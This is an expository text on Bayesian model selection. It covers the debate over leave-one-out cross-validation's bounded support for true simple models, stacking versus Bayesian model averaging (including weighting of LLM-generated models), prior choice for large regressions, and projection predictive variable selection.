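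Ding and colleagues accept that uniform guarantees are a valid concern, and recommend a minimax-optimal criterion such as AIC to forecasters who want protection against the worst case. They object to imposing the same standard on someone who wants an explanation. A method can avoid dropping weak but useful variables only by keeping many useless ones, and the analyst cannot then choose a simple model that others can interpret. Their example is medical researchers deciding which genes to study further in costly experiments. With 1,000 patients and 50 irrelevant genes whose measurements are uncorrelated, AIC would select about eight of the genes on average, while BIC would usually select none.

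## Is bounded support for a true simple model a defect of leave-one-out?

LOO sometimes selects a model that is too large because a superfluous parameter fits noise. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, describe a related problem in datasets that a simple model fits perfectly. In these datasets the larger model gains nothing from noise, but LOO's support for the simple model still levels off at a modest value as the data accumulate. The paper drew three published commentaries and a rejoinder, which disagree about whether this is a defect.

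### A law without exceptions

The first example concerns laws such as "all ravens are black". One model is the law itself, under which every case has a success probability of 1. In the other, the success rate θ is unknown and has a Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). This prior is uniform when a = b = 1. All n observed cases are successes.

1. The law gives each held-out case a probability of 1, so its total log-score is 0.
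2. After n − 1 successes, the posterior for θ is Beta(a + n − 1, b). The unknown-rate model therefore gives the held-out success a probability of (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).
3. This probability is the same for all n cases, so the law's lead is

$$n\log\frac{a+b+n-1}{a+n-1}=n\log\Big(1+\frac{b}{a+n-1}\Big)\;\to\;b.$$

The unknown-rate model loses only about b/n on each case, but there are n cases, so its total loss tends to b.

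With a uniform prior, the law's lead is n log(1 + 1/n). Its exponential, (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, is a ratio comparable to a Bayes factor, and it tends to e, or about 2.72, as n grows. The law's weight is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so it levels off at 0.731. The Bayes factor in favour of the law is n + 1, which grows without limit, because the unknown-rate model's marginal likelihood is the integral of θⁿ from 0 to 1, or 1/(n + 1).

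| n | LOO ratio | LOO weight of the law | Bayes factor | Posterior probability of the law (even prior odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.722 | 11 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 0.730 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 1,001 | 0.999 |

The Bayes factor scores the unknown-rate model as it learns, giving successive successes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In LOO, the model learns from n − 1 successes before each prediction. LOO with maximum likelihood does even worse, because the estimated success rate is exactly 1 and the ratio stays at 1 however many black ravens are observed.

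Gronau and Wagenmakers think that each new success should increase the support for the law. With the prior Beta(½, ½), LOO does the opposite, and the law's weight falls from 0.667 at n = 1 towards 0.622. They also criticize LOO because the limit depends on the prior through b. But at n = 100 the Bayes factor depends on it far more:

| Prior | LOO ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 1.65 | 18 |
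| Beta(1, 1) | 2.70 | 101 |
| Beta(1, 5) | 132 | 97 million |

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, defend the dependence of Bayes factors on the prior because a prior can express existing knowledge and an analyst can check how much the result changes under other reasonable priors. The same defence applies to LOO, so the more serious complaint is that its support for a true simple model does not keep growing with more data.

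### Balanced data and a zero mean

In the second example, the simple model fixes the success probability at 1/2, and exactly half of the cases are successes. In the third, the observations are normal with variance 1. The simple model fixes their mean at 0, and the larger model gives the mean a normal prior centred on 0. The sample mean is exactly 0.

In both examples the simple model's lead tends to 1 for any Beta or normal prior, so its weight again tends to 0.731. AIC gives the same weight, because its penalty of 2 for the extra parameter corresponds to a lead of 1 in log-score when the fit does not improve. The Bayes factor grows only like √n here. At n = 100 it is about 8 in the second example with a uniform prior, and about 10 in the third with a prior variance of 1.

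These datasets favour the simple model as much as any could. In the third example, the simple model's lead in large samples is 1 − z²/2, where z is the sample mean divided by its standard error. This is Stone's expression for one superfluous parameter with its sign reversed. If the true mean is 0 and the data show ordinary sampling variation, the median weight is 0.68 instead of 0.731. This supports a remark in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that the weights were surprisingly far from 0.5, partly because idealised data favour the simple model. The remark does not apply to the first example, because a law without exceptions always produces a sample without exceptions.

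### Does it matter which model wins?

In *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) call LOO's inconsistency a known and "essentially unimportant" property, for three main reasons.

They first argue that real problems are nearly always M-open, while the examples assume that the simple model is true. They suggest looking at cases where the larger model is true. Suppose the success rate is really 0.999. There is then a 90% chance that 100 cases contain no failure, in which case the LOO ratio of 2.7 and the Bayes factor of 101 both favour the false law that every case succeeds, and LOO's weaker support for it looks like an advantage. Anyone who adopted the law would give zero probability to a failure that happens once in a thousand cases.

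They are probably right about most applied work, but bounded support can also occur when every candidate is wrong. In the earlier tie between a straight line and the same line plus an unrelated covariate, LOO's support for leaving out the covariate stays bounded as the sample grows.

Gronau and Wagenmakers also argue that some simple models are exactly true. They describe an experiment on extrasensory perception in which people guess whether the next picture will appear on the left or the right. Half of the pictures appear on each side, in random order. If there is no extrasensory perception, they say, the chance of a correct guess is exactly 1/2. However, a participant who keeps count could beat chance in this design, because the side that has appeared less often so far is more likely to come next. Over 100 pictures, such a participant would average about 56 correct guesses. Choosing the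 side for each picture independently at random would fix this. Exact nulls therefore do exist, but they depend on design details that are easy to miss.

The second reason is that a LOO difference is an estimate, and analysts should consider its uncertainty before selecting a model. This is good general advice, but Vehtari and colleagues accept that it changes nothing in these examples. In the first example, every case adds the same amount to the law's lead, so the estimated standard error is zero. Taken literally, that would make the evidence for the law conclusive after two cases, but they warn that a sample with no variation is a poor guide to future data.

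Their third reason is that nested models eventually make the same predictions, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between them. For example, if exactly half of the cases are successes and the prior is uniform, both models give the next case a success probability of 1/2. They see little difference between reporting the simple model and reporting the larger one with θ ≈ 1/2. For prediction they usually prefer the larger model, if it passes model checks, because fixing a parameter can understate uncertainty.

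The unbroken law is different because it and the unknown-rate model disagree sharply about long runs of ravens. After 100 successes, the unknown-rate model gives the next success a probability of 101/102, close to the law's 1. But it gives a run of 100 further successes a probability of only 101/201, or about one half, while the law still gives it a probability of 1. LOO scores one case at a time, so its scores do not reflect this difference.

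### Explanation and relative plausibility

The *Rejoinder* replies that mathematical psychologists build models to understand how people think, and that prediction is only a means to this end. For example, a psychologist may want evidence that an experimental manipulation left some mental process unchanged, and want that evidence to grow with the amount of data.

For that purpose, bounded support is a limitation of LOO. With 5,000 successes in 10,000 cases, the LOO ratio is still 2.7, while the Bayes factor is about 80. The posterior of θ is also informative, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecaster has much less reason to object, because LOO estimates the difference in predictive performance, and there is none here.

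Gronau and Wagenmakers also argue that the distinction between M-open and M-closed tools is illusory. Bayes' rule contains no reference to a true model. In their view, a model's prior probability is always conditional on background knowledge, which determines the theories worth comparing, and the posterior probabilities measure how plausible these theories are relative to each other. If all of them describe the data badly, researchers should develop better ones and compare those.

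This correctly describes Bayes' rule, but it does not make the probabilities reliable. In the earlier fair-coin example, one of two equally wrong models usually received a posterior probability above 95% in large samples, so a high probability may not even be good evidence that a model is the better of the two. The setting still matters for interpreting the result.

Their other argument is that the objection to assigning probabilities to false models would apply equally to priors on parameters. Suppose a transplanted tumour takes hold in a mouse with probability (1/2)ᵏ, where k is a number of genes between 1 and 10. With a uniform prior and one success in six attempts, the most probable value is k = 3, at 27%, and the next transplant has a 14% probability of success. Both results are the same whether k is a parameter of one model or a label for ten models. Someone who rejects probabilities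 for the ten models because none is exactly true should therefore reject the prior on k as well.

This is a strong reply to an objection in principle, and Vehtari and colleagues accept part of it when they say that a larger and a smaller model can be seen as two priors on the same set of distributions. But a practical objection remains. LOO scores the predictions from a model's posterior on observations left out of that posterior, so a model that predicts badly gets a low score. Posterior probabilities across models do not show whether every model on the list predicts badly.

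The *Rejoinder* also objects that LOO uses later observations to predict earlier ones, although all data arrive in some order. This matters for time series. But when the order carries no information, predicting the third of 100 cases from the other 99 is no different from predicting the last from the first 99, so the objection seems weak.

### Scientific judgement

In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro thinks both sides expect too much from statistics. Navarro changes the first example so that one of the n cases is a failure. The law gives these data zero probability, while the unknown-rate model gives them 1/(n(n + 1)), so the Bayes factor rejects the law with certainty, even though it holds in every other case. Navarro argues that a working scientist would still prefer the law and attribute the failure to error. LOO with the log-score would also reject the law, because the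 law gives the failure zero probability.

Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that a single black swan does refute "all swans are white", and that people who keep the law really believe that almost all swans are white. They suggest writing this third model as a Beta(a, 1) prior with a large a. With a = 100 and one failure in 100 cases, the Bayes factor favours this model over the uniform prior by about 25 to 1. This supports Navarro's point, because the Bayes factor gives a sensible answer only after a scientist has realized that the original law was too strict.

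Navarro considers the example contrived and does not use it to argue against Bayes factors. The larger concern is that both Bayes factors and cross-validation judge a model by how well it predicts data from the same source, while scientists often want a theory to hold in new experiments. Lee and Navarro collected similarity ratings for nine coloured shapes. The best statistical solution represented the shapes in four dimensions. Models using this representation did badly on a task where people sorted the same shapes into categories, because it had no separate dimension for a feature such as "circle or not". A six-dimensional representation worked better. Holding out some of the similarity ratings would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only in the sorting task.

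In later work, Navarro and colleagues mostly ignored the overall fit of a model of human reasoning. They listed the main patterns in people's judgements, such as two curves crossing as the number of examples increased, and checked whether the model produced them under most parameter values. This is closer to testing an explanation, although the result depends on which patterns the researchers choose.

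### Hypotheses that do not overlap

In the third commentary, Shiffrin and Chandramouli proposed comparing hypotheses that share no parameter values. According to the *Rejoinder*, they showed that LOO becomes consistent when the null hypothesis is an interval and the alternative excludes that interval.

For example, suppose the null is that the success rate is at most 51%, the alternative is that it is higher, and the true rate is 50%. The alternative can get no closer to the truth than 51%, so it loses about 0.0002 in log-score per case. The null's lead therefore averages about 10 after 50,000 cases and continues to grow. With a point null and an unrestricted alternative, the alternative can get arbitrarily close to the null, so the lead stays bounded.

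This solution requires a scientist to say how large an effect must be to matter. A narrower margin requires more data, and LOO still cannot settle the question if the true rate is exactly 51%. Gronau and Wagenmakers object that researchers should be able to test their theories as they stand. They also point out that it may be hard to tell whether two complex models with different parameters overlap at all.

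### When the standard error misleads

Vehtari and colleagues recommend reporting a LOO difference with its standard error, which is √n times the standard deviation of the n differences in log-score. Analysts often treat the error in the difference as normal and calculate the probability that one model predicts better. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, find that this can mislead when the models make similar predictions, when they fit badly because of outliers, or when the sample is small.

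The normal-mean example shows the first problem. If the true mean is 0, the larger model predicts slightly worse because it estimates the mean, and the simple model's real advantage over n new observations is about z²/2. LOO estimates this advantage as 1 − z²/2. The estimate is therefore highest when the real advantage is zero, as in Gronau and Wagenmakers' third example, and falls as the real advantage rises.

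The error in the estimate is 1 − z², which has a standard deviation of 1.41 at every large sample size. The reported standard error is about |z|, which is below 1.41 in 84% of samples and has a median of 0.67. The error is also strongly skewed. Sivula and colleagues prove that its skewness tends to −2.8 when the extra coefficient is zero, and to 0 when it is not. In simulations with 16 to 1,024 observations, they found the same negative relation between the estimated and real differences, and standard errors that were usually too small when the effect or the sample was small. Resampling the individual differences did not help, because they contain little information about the skewness of the error. However, choosing the wrong one of two such similar models makes a forecaster's predictions only slightly worse.

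Outliers can cause larger mistakes. In the simulations, one observation with its mean shifted by 20 standard deviations biased the estimated difference, sometimes enough to reverse its sign. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) gives a real example from a study of 18 people whose sleep was restricted. One model let reaction times worsen at a different rate for each person, and the other used a common rate. With normal noise, the first model led by 13 with a standard error of 9.8. Two observations were clear outliers, so Vehtari replaced the normal noise with a t-distribution. The lead rose to 45, with a standard error of 8.6.

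Cross-validation is usually recommended for M-open problems. In a blog post about the study, Aki Vehtari explains that it works poorly when models are badly misspecified, but that a false model can still describe the data well enough for the comparison to work. Even with a bad model, LOO can detect large differences. The standard error also leaves out errors in computing the LOO scores. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2026) shows that even refitting the model for every held-out observation can give a wrong answer, and provides diagnostics to detect this.

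Vehtari's small-sample case study uses the energy content of milk from 17 primate species. A model with both brain composition and body mass scored 4.0 higher than the model with neither, with a standard error of 2.4. Under the normal approximation, the larger model has a 95% chance of predicting better. Vehtari suggests doubling the standard error as a rough correction for the small sample, which lowers the chance to about 80%. The 95% posterior intervals for both coefficients exclude zero, so the posterior gives clearer evidence of the two effects than the comparison of predictions does.

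In the blog post, Vehtari gives a rule of thumb, presented as a personal opinion, that the standard error is likely to be reliable if the models fit reasonably well, there are more than about 100 observations, and the difference exceeds 4. In the second and third of Gronau and Wagenmakers' examples, the difference tends to 1, so an analyst following this rule would treat the models as too close to separate, however much data they had.

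An analyst could also keep the simple model unless the larger one's LOO score is more than 4 higher. In the normal mean example, the analyst would then include an unnecessary parameter in about 0.16% of large samples, compared with 16% when always choosing the model with the higher score. The rate would still not fall to zero as n grew, and the analyst would accept a real effect only if its estimate were more than about 3.2 standard errors from zero. Vehtari and colleagues would more often keep the larger model when the scores are close, so the choice of default can matter more than the LOO score.

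## If no candidate is true, should one model be selected at all?

An analyst who believes that none of the candidates is true does not have to select one. The analyst can instead average the predictions of several models, or fit a larger model that contains them as special cases. Both approaches often predict better than any single candidate, but some purposes still require one small model.

### Why Bayesian model averaging settles on one model

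Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by the model's posterior probability. If one candidate on a fixed list is closest to the truth in KL divergence, it eventually receives nearly all the weight, as the 25% rule for late buses did. This happens even if the other candidates are almost as close, and even if a mixture of several models would be much closer to the truth than any one of them. The method assumes that a single model produced all n observations, so its weights reflect only uncertainty about which model that was.

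Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates also have variance 1, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so none is true. Suppose the sample average is exactly 3.4. With 15 observations and equal prior probabilities, model averaging gives 82% of the weight to the candidate with mean 3 and 18% to the one with mean 4. With 100 observations, the candidate with mean 3 gets 99.995%. The extra data make the predictions worse, raising the expected loss per observation under the log-score from about 0.03 to 0.08.

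### How stacking chooses the weights

Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 as a way to combine point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. It chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as good as possible:

1. For each observation i and each model k, compute the leave-one-out density $p_{ik}$, as in LOO.
2. Among all sets of weights that are non-negative and sum to one, find the set that gives the mixture the highest average log-score,

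$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\big(w_1p_{i1}+w_2p_{i2}+\dots+w_Kp_{iK}\big).$$

3. Fit every model to all n observations and mix their predictions using these weights.

The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so the score evaluates the mixture's predictions. A model that predicts badly on its own can still receive a large weight if it does well on the observations that the other models predict poorly.

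In the earlier fair-coin example, one wrong model has a 40% chance of heads and the other has 60%. Suppose 100 tosses give 53 heads. Neither model has parameters to estimate, so the leave-one-out probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6. If the 60% model has weight w, the mixture's chance of heads is 0.4 + 0.2w. The log-score is highest when this equals the observed share of heads, 0.53, so the 60% model gets a weight of 0.65.

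| Prediction | Chance of heads | Expected loss per future toss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% model | 0.40 | 0.0204 |
| 60% model | 0.60 | 0.0204 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.584 | 0.0143 |
| Stacking | 0.53 | 0.0018 |

Stacking does well here because the truth lies between the candidates. If the coin had landed heads 65 times, stacking would have given the 60% model all the weight, since its constraints allow no mixture that predicts more than 60% heads.

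The constraints guarantee that the mixture is a probability distribution. Point predictions do not need this guarantee, and the constraints can make them worse. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the covariates are independent and all three terms have mean 0 and variance 1. One model predicts y using x₁ and the other using x₂, so each has an expected squared error of 2. The best weights that sum to one are ½ and ½, which reduce the error to 1.5, but giving both models a weight of 1 reduces it to 1. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) notes that requiring only that the weights be positive may improve predictions in the M-complete and M-open settings.

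### How stacking performs

In the example with eight normal distributions, the best mixture gives 62% of the weight to the candidate with mean 3 and 38% to the one with mean 4. Its expected loss is 0.011 per observation, compared with 0.080 for the best single candidate. The mixture still differs from the true distribution, because its variance is about 1.24 instead of 1. In 500 simulations by Yao and colleagues, with sample sizes from 3 to 200, stacking had a better average log-score than Bayesian model averaging except in extremely small samples.

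They also added copies of the candidate with mean 4 to the list, keeping n at 15. This made model averaging worse because each copy has its own prior probability. If the sample average is 3.4, a single copy receives 18% of the weight, but five copies together receive 53%. Stacking's predictions were essentially unchanged, since only the total weight of identical models affects the mixture.

In another of their experiments, all 15 covariates affected the response, but each candidate regression included only one. Stacking had the best log-score of the seven methods they compared. Bayesian model averaging did better than selecting one model, but it lost this advantage as n grew and its weights concentrated on a single regression.

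Stacking weights can be unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out scores were poor estimates when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. Stacking also helps little if the candidates all make similar predictions. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2022) say in *Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* that it is most effective when different models do well for different inputs, so they let the weights vary with the inputs.

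### Models written by a language model

In Large Language Bayes, a language model writes many candidate statistical models from a description of a problem. There is no reason to presume any of them is true. The original version combines them by Bayesian model averaging. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with an approximate form of stacking that also penalizes weights far from those of model averaging.

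They tested it on the annual losses that US counties expect from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task used 250 generated programs, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Model averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one model in all three tasks. Stacking gave the leading model 76% of the weight for hurricanes, 59% for floods and 67% for wildfires, but the two methods' test scores differed by less than 0.02 for hurricanes and less than 0.03 for wildfires. For floods, the scores agreed to three decimal places, which suggests that the two models sharing the weight made nearly identical predictions. More evenly spread weights are therefore not evidence that the predictions are better, or even that the models differ much.

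### Gronau and Wagenmakers' objections

Gronau and Wagenmakers accept that stacking may be valuable for prediction, but they object to using its weights to measure how plausible each model is. Their main example splits a single model, with a uniform prior on an unknown success rate, into three models, one for rates below 0.25, one for rates from 0.25 to 0.75, and one for rates above 0.75. The data are 10 successes in 20 cases.

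If the prior probabilities of the three models are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, Bayesian model averaging gives exactly the same predictions as the original model, and the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99. Stacking gives the middle model a weight of 0 and each outer model a weight of ½. The leave-one-out probabilities show why:

| Held-out case | Low rates | Middle rates | High rates | Half low, half high |
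|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.2206 | 0.4786 | 0.7758 | 0.4982 |
| Failure | 0.7758 | 0.4786 | 0.2206 | 0.4982 |

When we hold out a success, the remaining data contain 9 successes in 19 cases, so the middle model predicts slightly less than an even chance of success. It predicts slightly more than an even chance when we hold out a failure. The outer models' predictions change less because the data already push their estimates against the boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75, and their errors nearly cancel in the mixture.

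The objection is correct, and it applies to some forecasts as well as to explanation. For the next single case, both methods give an even chance of success, so a forecaster loses nothing by stacking. But for the next 100 cases together, the middle model predicts about 50 successes, while the stacked mixture predicts either about 22 or about 78 and gives almost no probability to totals near 50.

The problem comes partly from scoring one case at a time. Suppose we hold out one success and one failure and score them jointly. The middle model gives this pair, in a given order, a probability of about 0.24, and each outer model gives it about 0.17. Stacking on such pairs would put all the weight on the middle model. In the original version, the outer models' total log-score advantage is only 0.8, which is also far too small to count as evidence against the middle model.

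Their other example is a law without exceptions. After two white swans, stacking gives "all swans are white" a weight of 1 against a model in which the proportion of white swans is unknown. Vehtari and colleagues reply that this follows from assuming that the sample represents future data. That explains the result, but the assumption is unreasonable with two swans. Stacking is also the riskier method for a forecaster here, because it predicts with certainty that the next swan will be white, whereas Bayesian model averaging with even prior odds and a uniform prior on the proportion gives this a probability of 94%.

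### One large model

In the example with two covariates, a regression on both x₁ and x₂ contains the two smaller models as special cases. Its expected squared error approaches 1 as n grows, while that of the best mixture with weights that sum to one stays at 1.5. Yao and colleagues would rather build such a larger model than average separate ones, and recommend stacking mainly when a larger model is too hard to build or fit. Vehtari and colleagues also prefer building the larger model.

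Vehtari and colleagues say that overfitting, the usual worry about large models, can be seen as the result of a prior that is too flat. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *To select or not to select*. They call a prior predictively consistent if the variance it implies for the model's systematic part, such as the regression function, stays bounded and stabilizes as the model grows.

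Independent priors on the coefficients often fail this test. If p standardised covariates have independent normal coefficients with mean 0 and variance 1, the regression function has a prior variance of p. With 30 covariates and noise variance 1, the prior implies that the covariates explain about 97% of the variation in the response, which few analysts would believe.

One alternative is the R2D2 prior, which puts a distribution on R², the share of the variation that the covariates explain, and then divides the explained variance randomly among the coefficients. In Riha and colleagues' version, R² has a prior mean of one third. For standardised covariates, the prior expectation of the explained variance then equals the noise variance, whether there are 5 covariates or 500, because each coefficient is smaller on average when there are more covariates.

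### Selection compared with keeping the full model

Riha and colleagues first compared an intercept-only model with a regression on one covariate. They drew 20 or 100 observations with noise variance 1 and a true slope between 0.01 and 1, and repeated each setting 500 times with 2,000 test observations. The slope had either a standard normal prior or the R2D2 prior. They compared always using the full model with four other strategies:

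- keep the covariate only if the Bayes factor in its favour exceeds 6
- select the model with the higher LOO score
- average the two models by their posterior probabilities
- stack them.

When the slope was very small, the intercept-only model predicted slightly better than the full model, because estimating the slope added more error than leaving it out. With n = 100 and the normal prior, the full model was better by more than 4 in total log-score once the slope exceeded about 0.3. At intermediate slopes, all four strategies lost some accuracy because they sometimes dropped the covariate or gave it too little weight. Over the whole range, the full model had the best expected performance.

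Selecting by Bayes factor was especially likely to produce larger losses. With 100 observations and the normal prior, the Bayes factor exceeds 6 only when the estimated slope is at least about 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the true slope is 0.2, this rule drops the covariate in about 81% of samples, compared with about 28% for LOO, even though keeping it would improve predictions on average. Most differences from the best model were still below 4, so the choice of strategy rarely had a large effect in this simple problem.

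The prior had a larger effect in models with more covariates. In one experiment, 30 correlated covariates all affected the response and together explained half of its variance. They were added to the model one at a time. With 100 observations and independent normal priors, the predictions got worse as the model grew, so selecting a smaller model would have helped. With the R2D2 prior, they did not get worse, even with all 30 covariates. Riha and colleagues conclude that when selection improves predictions, the analyst should first suspect the prior.

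In both of these experiments, the largest model contained the truth, which favours keeping that model. The one-covariate results were similar when the noise had slightly heavier tails than the models assumed, a mild form of misspecification. A more demanding test used 50 observations from a curve that none of the candidates contained. Predictions from ordinary polynomials got worse at high degrees, while those from Gaussian processes and penalized splines, which control the whole function instead of each coefficient, remained stable as the models became more flexible. The evidence covers only additive models with no more parameters than observations, so it does not show that a large model is always safe.

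A prior that works well for prediction can also distort an explanation. Riha and colleagues simulated a randomised trial with 150 participants, a treatment and 100 other covariates. When the treatment and covariates together explained 20% of the variation, and the treatment accounted for a fifth of that, the results for the treatment effect were:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Root mean squared error |
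|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 92% | 0.27 |
| All covariates, one R2D2 prior for everything | 12% | 0.61 |
| All covariates, separate prior for the treatment | 90% | 0.27 |

The shared prior favoured small effects for all 101 variables, including the treatment, and so shrank the estimated treatment effect heavily towards zero. With a separate prior for the treatment, the intervals were slightly shorter than those from the treatment-only model and still had the right coverage.

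### When a single smaller model is still needed

A hospital that measured 50 variables in a study may only be able to afford to measure five for each future patient. A doctor may need a risk score that fits on a card, and researchers writing a scientific article may need a model that readers can understand and check. Averaging does not meet these needs, because a stacked prediction still requires every variable used by any model with a positive weight.

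Averaged coefficients can also be hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues analysed 94 observations on US Senate elections, using two highly correlated measures of how well a candidate's positions matched those of voters. They combined 48 regressions, none of which contained both measures. Stacking gave almost no weight to the regressions containing one particular measure, so that measure's averaged coefficient was 0.00. The measure may still matter to voters, since the other one carries much of the same information.

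Projection is a way to obtain a smaller model without giving up the large one. The analyst first fits and checks the large model, which then serves as the reference. For each posterior draw θ\* of its parameters, the projection onto a smaller model is

$$\theta_\perp=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde y_i\mid\theta_*)\,\|\,q(\tilde y_i\mid\theta)\big),$$

where p is the reference model's prediction and q the smaller model's. In linear regression with normal noise, this amounts to fitting the smaller model by least squares to the reference model's predictions instead of the original responses. A search adds one variable at a time and stops when the smaller model predicts about as well as the reference.

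Suppose the reference model has three uncorrelated, standardised covariates with coefficients 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02, and noise variance 1. If we ignore the uncertainty in these values, leaving out the third covariate lowers the log-score by 0.0002 per observation, or 0.02 for 100 observations. Leaving out the second lowers it by 0.043 per observation, or 4.3 in total. The analyst can therefore drop the third covariate with almost no loss of predictive accuracy, but would probably keep the second unless it was expensive to measure.

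Ordinary selection compares models by how well they predict noisy responses. Piironen and Vehtari found that searching for the highest LOO score can lead to an overfitted model, especially when data are scarce and there are many candidates. Projection reduces this problem because the reference model has already filtered out much of the noise. Riha and colleagues tested projection with 100 or 200 observations and 50 covariates, 15 of which had real effects. Using a full model with the R2D2 prior as the reference, they found small models that predicted very well.

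Projection treats the problem as M-complete, so its results depend on the quality of the reference model. It also looks for a set of variables sufficient for prediction, so it may exclude a variable with a real effect if a correlated one can replace it. That suits the hospital, but not a geneticist who wants to find every gene that affects a disease.
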